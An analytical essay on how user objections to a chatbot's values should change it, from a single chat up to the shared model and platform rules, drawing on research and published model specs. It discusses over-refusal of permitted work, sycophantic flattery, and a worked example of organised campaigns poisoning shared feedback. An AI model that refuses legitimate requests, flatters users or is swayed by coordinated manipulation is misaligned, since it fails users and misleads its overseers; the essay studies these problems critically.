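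Changes to one chat or account are easy to undo and mostly affect the person who asked for them, which is a good reason to make the smallest change that deals with the objection. But if a thousand users each correct the same insult in their own chats, the next user will still see it.

### Why users should be able to steer

Fan and colleagues use the term "user-driven value alignment" to describe how their participants identified and challenged output they saw as harmful and tried to bring the AI into line with their own values. The researchers object to leaving this to developers because users supply training data but have no direct control over what happens to it, and because one general set of values fits some communities badly.

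They argue mainly that everyday users notice harms that expert testers miss, because some harms appear only in a particular setting. The user in the example, unlike any rater, knows how their family lives. Arzberger and colleagues add that a model trained on one pooled signal can't recognise when generally reasonable behaviour is wrong in a particular place. They also criticise designs that only let individuals adjust their own assistant, because these give people no way to act together.

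The definition depends on what the user sees as harmful, so it covers a user who wants more prejudice as well as one who wants less. Fan and colleagues studied people who wanted less, and distinguished them from people who "jailbreak" chatbots, or trick them into getting around their safety training. This distinction is sensible, but it comes from a judgement about prejudice, not from the idea that users should be in control.

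### Why some harms are the platform's job

Xiao and colleagues argue that users who seem to be negotiating with a companion chatbot are doing "unilateral safety work". When two people quarrel, both have something to lose, both remember what they agreed, and whoever was at fault can make amends. A companion chatbot holds no grudge and has no reputation to protect. It forgets or overrides the limits a user has set, and it apologises on request without anyone becoming accountable for the harm.

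They apply the argument to their own tool. Minion could help a user in the moment, but by offering a reply to every insult it could also make it seem normal that users should deal with insults. They would offer such help only if three conditions hold together:

- The conflict is an ordinary disagreement, for example about hobbies.
- The user chooses to call on the tool.
- Working through the disagreement is worth something to the user.

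They would not ask users to negotiate when a companion attacks their identity or dignity, or when the character's design or the platform's policy rules out any real concession. In those cases they want the platform to prevent, detect and redress the harm. Tools for users should at most help them name the harm, set a limit, leave or reach a human.

Xiao and colleagues present this as their own moral position, which their data inform but don't prove. The position is most convincing about amends, since a company, unlike a character, can compensate people or answer for a decision in public. It is less convincing about memory, which is a product feature. A chatbot that reliably kept to a saved limit would spare users much of the repetition that wore out Minion's participants.

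The argument also leaves open whose limits should count. Relying on each user's own sense of harm suits a study of users' experience, but a company can't enforce opposite boundaries in one shared model. Users also described platforms' interventions, such as filters, deleted messages and forced resets, as blunt and opaque. Xiao and colleagues would prefer a clear way for users to step outside a story, have the system respect that, and return when they choose.

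### Clashes that nobody foresaw

Developers can't list every value clash in advance, because whether an answer offends depends on the setting and on how serious a mistake would be there. Some researchers therefore want AI systems to make breakdowns detectable, correctable and accountable wherever they arise. Before release, the people affected would review the system's requirements as a set. During use, the system would either keep a record for later checking or actively help people fix the problem. Evaluators would then judge how well each repair episode in the logs met the three criteria.

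In the mother's case, the model could make its assumption detectable by writing, "I'm assuming that your mother would move out." The user could correct it in one message, and later answers about falls and money would reflect the change. Accountability would require someone at the company to know how often the assumption causes trouble and to answer for leaving it in place. That would supply part of what Xiao and colleagues find missing in a companion.

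The proposal's examples are a service robot's error logs and a coffee-ordering chatbot. A customer and a café can usually agree on which coffee the customer ordered. But people who disagree about family duty might notice an AI's assumption immediately, correct it easily, and still disagree about which default everyone else should get.

### Limits that hold whatever a user says

OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* (October 2026) says the company's models need to understand human values so that they can use good judgement in situations their instructions don't cover. The Model Spec is OpenAI's public description of how its models should behave. According to the summary in Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026), OpenAI sets the boundaries, developers direct their applications within them, and users direct the model's work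 subject to both.

Constantin (2026) writes in *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values* that most of OpenAI's rules are defaults that users and developers can change, with firm limits only where people need protection. Mowshowitz (2026) explains in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* that users must override some defaults explicitly, while context alone can override the weakest ones.

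The main argument for firm limits is that an answer may harm someone who isn't in the chat, and the user's approval is no evidence that this person would accept it. Also, if users could get past a limit by persisting, it would stop only those who gave up. Anthropic says fixed rules make a model's behaviour easier to predict and test, but can work badly in situations nobody anticipated. It therefore reserves "hard constraints" for a few especially high-stakes behaviours. Fortune (2026) gives the example of never providing meaningful help with a bioweapons attack.

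For most value clashes, such as one over the care of an ageing parent, the defaults matter more than rules like the one about bioweapons. According to a passage of the Spec that Mowshowitz quotes, a model that seeks immediate approval serves people badly, but one that "privately decides what someone 'really' wants" puts its own judgement in place of theirs. The model can point out that a user might regret sending an angry email, but it shouldn't treat that prediction as the user's decision. By the same reasoning, it could mention how exhausting it can be to care for a parent at home and still help plan it.

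Critics can fairly ask who gave the companies this authority. Anthropic's *Claude’s Constitution* describes itself as the final authority on the company's vision for Claude. In *Professor Yuval Shany discusses Claude's new constitution in latest article*, Shany credits the document with real transparency, including about generally putting Anthropic's interests before those of users. Such transparency lets people criticise a priority but gives them no say in setting it. OpenAI has asked the public where they disagree with the new Spec's balance, which at least gives objections a way to influence the platform's rules.

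The documents may also give little help where models need it most. Mowshowitz complains that many of the Spec's new examples have overdetermined answers, so they don't teach a model what to do in difficult cases. Kembery, Lambert and colleagues (2026) note in *Emerging International Best Practices for AI Model Specs* that there is little independent guidance for writing such documents. Both companies admit that their models fall short of what they have published, so a written promise to respect users is weak evidence about how a chatbot treats them.

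### Three harder cases

The positions are easier to compare using invented cases in which different people have something at stake. In each case, a user objects and a developer has to decide whether the objection should change the model, and for whom. The table shows one proposed way to divide up the changes.

| Place | The model calls a male nurse "she" | A user with diabetes wants to fast for Ramadan | The model won't write that an immigrant group is lazy and dishonest |
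|---|---|---|---|
| This chat | Correct it and use "he" | Plan meals around the fast and explain the risks | Keep the refusal, and offer to help criticise a policy |
| Settings or memory | Save "use he", if the user agrees | Save the fast with an end date, if the user agrees | No change |
| A community's version | None needed | A mosque's assistant may expect questions about fasting | No change |
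| The shared model | Stop guessing gender from jobs | Treat a religious duty as a real constraint on a plan | Correct any refusals of legitimate criticism or fiction |
| The platform's rules | Forbid taunting users about their gender | Require honest medical warnings | Keep the limit, and explain it publicly |

Suppose the model misgenders the nurse while drafting his reference letter, and he replies, "I'm a man." All the positions support an immediate correction, because he knows best how he should be addressed and nobody else loses anything. If the model instead insists that a trans man is "really" a woman, Xiao and colleagues' argument applies fully, since he shouldn't have to win a debate about his identity to get a letter.

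The positions conflict if the user also objects to a balanced account of the debate about trans athletes. OpenAI wants its models to approach questions objectively unless a user explicitly asks for a particular perspective. The user might answer that being balanced about who he is insults him, and a definition of harm based on the user's own experience would count that insult as harm. A developer can respect his pronouns without agreeing that his objection should change what everyone else reads about sports policy.

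**The fast.** The model suggests lunch at noon, and the user, who takes insulin, explains that they are fasting from dawn to sunset. Here, too, the positions largely agree that the plan should fit the duty to fast. But people on insulin who fast risk dangerously low blood sugar, whatever their faith. A good answer would schedule meals before dawn and after sunset, warn about that risk, and urge the user to see a doctor before the first day, since the doses may have to change. It could mention that Islamic teaching commonly exempts people whom fasting would harm, and leave the decision to the user.

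A cautious developer might prefer that the model refuse to give any fasting plan to people with diabetes. That would protect anyone who then gave up the idea, but others would fast without advice. Supporters of user control would reasonably reject such a rule as paternalism. The opposite mistake is to soften the medical warning because the user finds it disrespectful. The user's values can determine the aim of the plan, but they don't change the effect of insulin.

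The third user objects to a refusal, telling the model that it is imposing its politics and that free speech matters to them. This is a value clash by the same definition as the others, so a developer can't dismiss it as having no values at stake. Taken alone, the principle that users should steer by their own values supports this user, but the other positions don't, because the post would harm people who aren't in the chat and can't object.

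The user may still have found a real fault. A model can wrongly refuse to criticise a government's immigration policy, write a bigoted character for a novel or summarise a hostile pamphlet. A reviewer should read the original request before setting the objection aside. If the refusal was a mistake, the shared model should be corrected, because others will get the same refusal. If it was correct, the model shouldn't change, however often the objection is repeated. OpenAI's *Usage policies* (2026) promise users as much control as is compatible with safety, but warn that people who circumvent the safeguards may lose access.

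Jokes are a harder case because a comedian may want to mock a group they belong to, and the model can't confirm their membership. A developer could allow such jokes only in a comedy club's own assistant, but people would share them outside the setting that made them acceptable. Supporters of user control will accept that risk more readily than a company that has to answer for the result.

### The costs of adapting to one person

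Adapting a chatbot's answers to each person can hide disagreement. The user and their sister might each ask about their mother from an account with saved notes about their own views. Each could receive advice that supports their side, take it for a neutral opinion and bring it to the family argument. A researcher who tested the chatbot from a new account would see neither answer.

Showing which saved notes influenced an answer would help, as would a button for answering without them. But according to Mowshowitz, under the new Spec the model should use what it knows about a user silently or naturally where possible. This makes conversation smoother and is probably right for most preferences. In advice about a family dispute, though, it would be better for the model to state the influence, because users would otherwise find it harder to detect.

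Adaptation can also turn into flattery, for example if a saved note about family care makes the model readier to call the sister selfish. Newsroom America reports that, under the Spec, context can inform the model's understanding of what people prefer, but the model shouldn't adopt a perspective merely because it thinks the user wants to hear it. These two instructions can conflict. A record of past thumbs-ups for criticism of the sister is evidence of what the user likes, but the model ought to ignore it here.

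A year of saved objections would also reveal a lot about someone's religion, sexuality and family quarrels. Narrow notes reduce that risk. "Use he" is enough to prevent misgendering, whereas "the user is a trans man" could out him to anyone who shares the account. The second note might also worsen his answers, because models in an earlier test gave more guarded answers when a profile stated the user's identity. Some notes should expire, because a person who fasted last year may be too ill to fast this year.

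### The costs of changing everyone's model

A shared update saves later users from having to make the same objection, but it can impose the majority's values on everyone. In the two-answer example, the pooled score hid a minority with firm views. Developers can sometimes avoid choosing between competing values by having the model ask a question first, but then everyone has to answer it, including people who would have been happy with what the model would have assumed.

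Let p be the share of users for whom the assumption is wrong, h the harm that a wrong assumption does to each of them, and q the cost of the question to each user. Asking is better on average when

p × h > q, or p > q/h

If a wrong assumption is 20 times as bad as a needless question, the model should ask whenever the assumption would be wrong for more than 5 per cent of users. If it is only twice as bad, the threshold is 50 per cent. A minority can therefore justify a change to the default even when it is outnumbered. The formula doesn't settle who should choose the figure of 20, and people who have never felt insulted by the assumption will probably set it too low.

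Organised groups can exploit shared updates. Fan and colleagues cite a report that Microsoft's Bing Chat produced discriminatory output after data from its users "polluted" it. Suppose 100,000 ordinary users see the care-home advice and 2,000 of them object once each. A campaign of 300 people could outnumber those objections by sending ten each, asking for the model to condemn care homes altogether.

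| Method of counting | The campaign's share |
|---|---|
| Every message | 3,000 of 5,000 (60%) |
| One objection per account | 300 of 2,300 (13%) |
| A random sample of 1,000 accounts that saw the answer | About 3 of 1,000 (0.3%) |

Counting each account once helps unless the campaigners open 3,000 accounts, which would bring their share of the objections back to 60 per cent. Even then, they would make up only about 29 of the 1,000 people in the random sample. Developers should therefore use volunteered objections to find problems and a random sample to estimate how many people share them. A sample can still miss a small group with a strong case, such as trans users whom the model misgenders, so developers shouldn't treat its result as a vote on whether to help them.

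### Turning a critique into a written rule

Training on a user's message changes a model's weights in ways that nobody can read. A written rule is easier to inspect and dispute. Developers can already train on such rules with Constitutional AI, in which, as Fortune explains, the model uses them to critique and revise its own responses. A tool could draft rules from users' critiques and either supply them for this training or add them to the instructions for a single account.

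The hard part is deciding how general the rule should be. "In our family parents live with the children" could produce any of these:

| Draft rule | Suitable place | Likely failure |
|---|---|---|
| "Plan for my mother to live with us" | This chat | The next chat starts from the old assumption |
| "My family cares for parents at home" | The user's memory | It biases the answer when the user is exhausted and asks about care homes |
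| "Ask where the parent and the family want her to live before recommending an arrangement" | The shared model | It annoys people who have already said so |
| "Never recommend a care home" | None | It fails people who need or want one |

A language model could write all four, but one sentence isn't enough to determine which of them the user meant. A well-designed tool would show the user how each draft changes the answers to several other requests, including one in which a parent asks to move into a care home. Seeing that answer might lead the user to narrow a rule that had sounded right in the abstract.

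A rule for the shared model needs more than the approval of the person whose objection led to it. People who have chosen care homes should test the rule with their own requests. Reviewers should keep the original objection beside the rule, because "ask first" leaves out the reproach in "you don't send your mother away". Examples should come from disputed cases, to avoid the weakness that Mowshowitz found in OpenAI's examples. The company should also record who approved the rule and when it will be reviewed, so that the next person who objects knows whom to contact.
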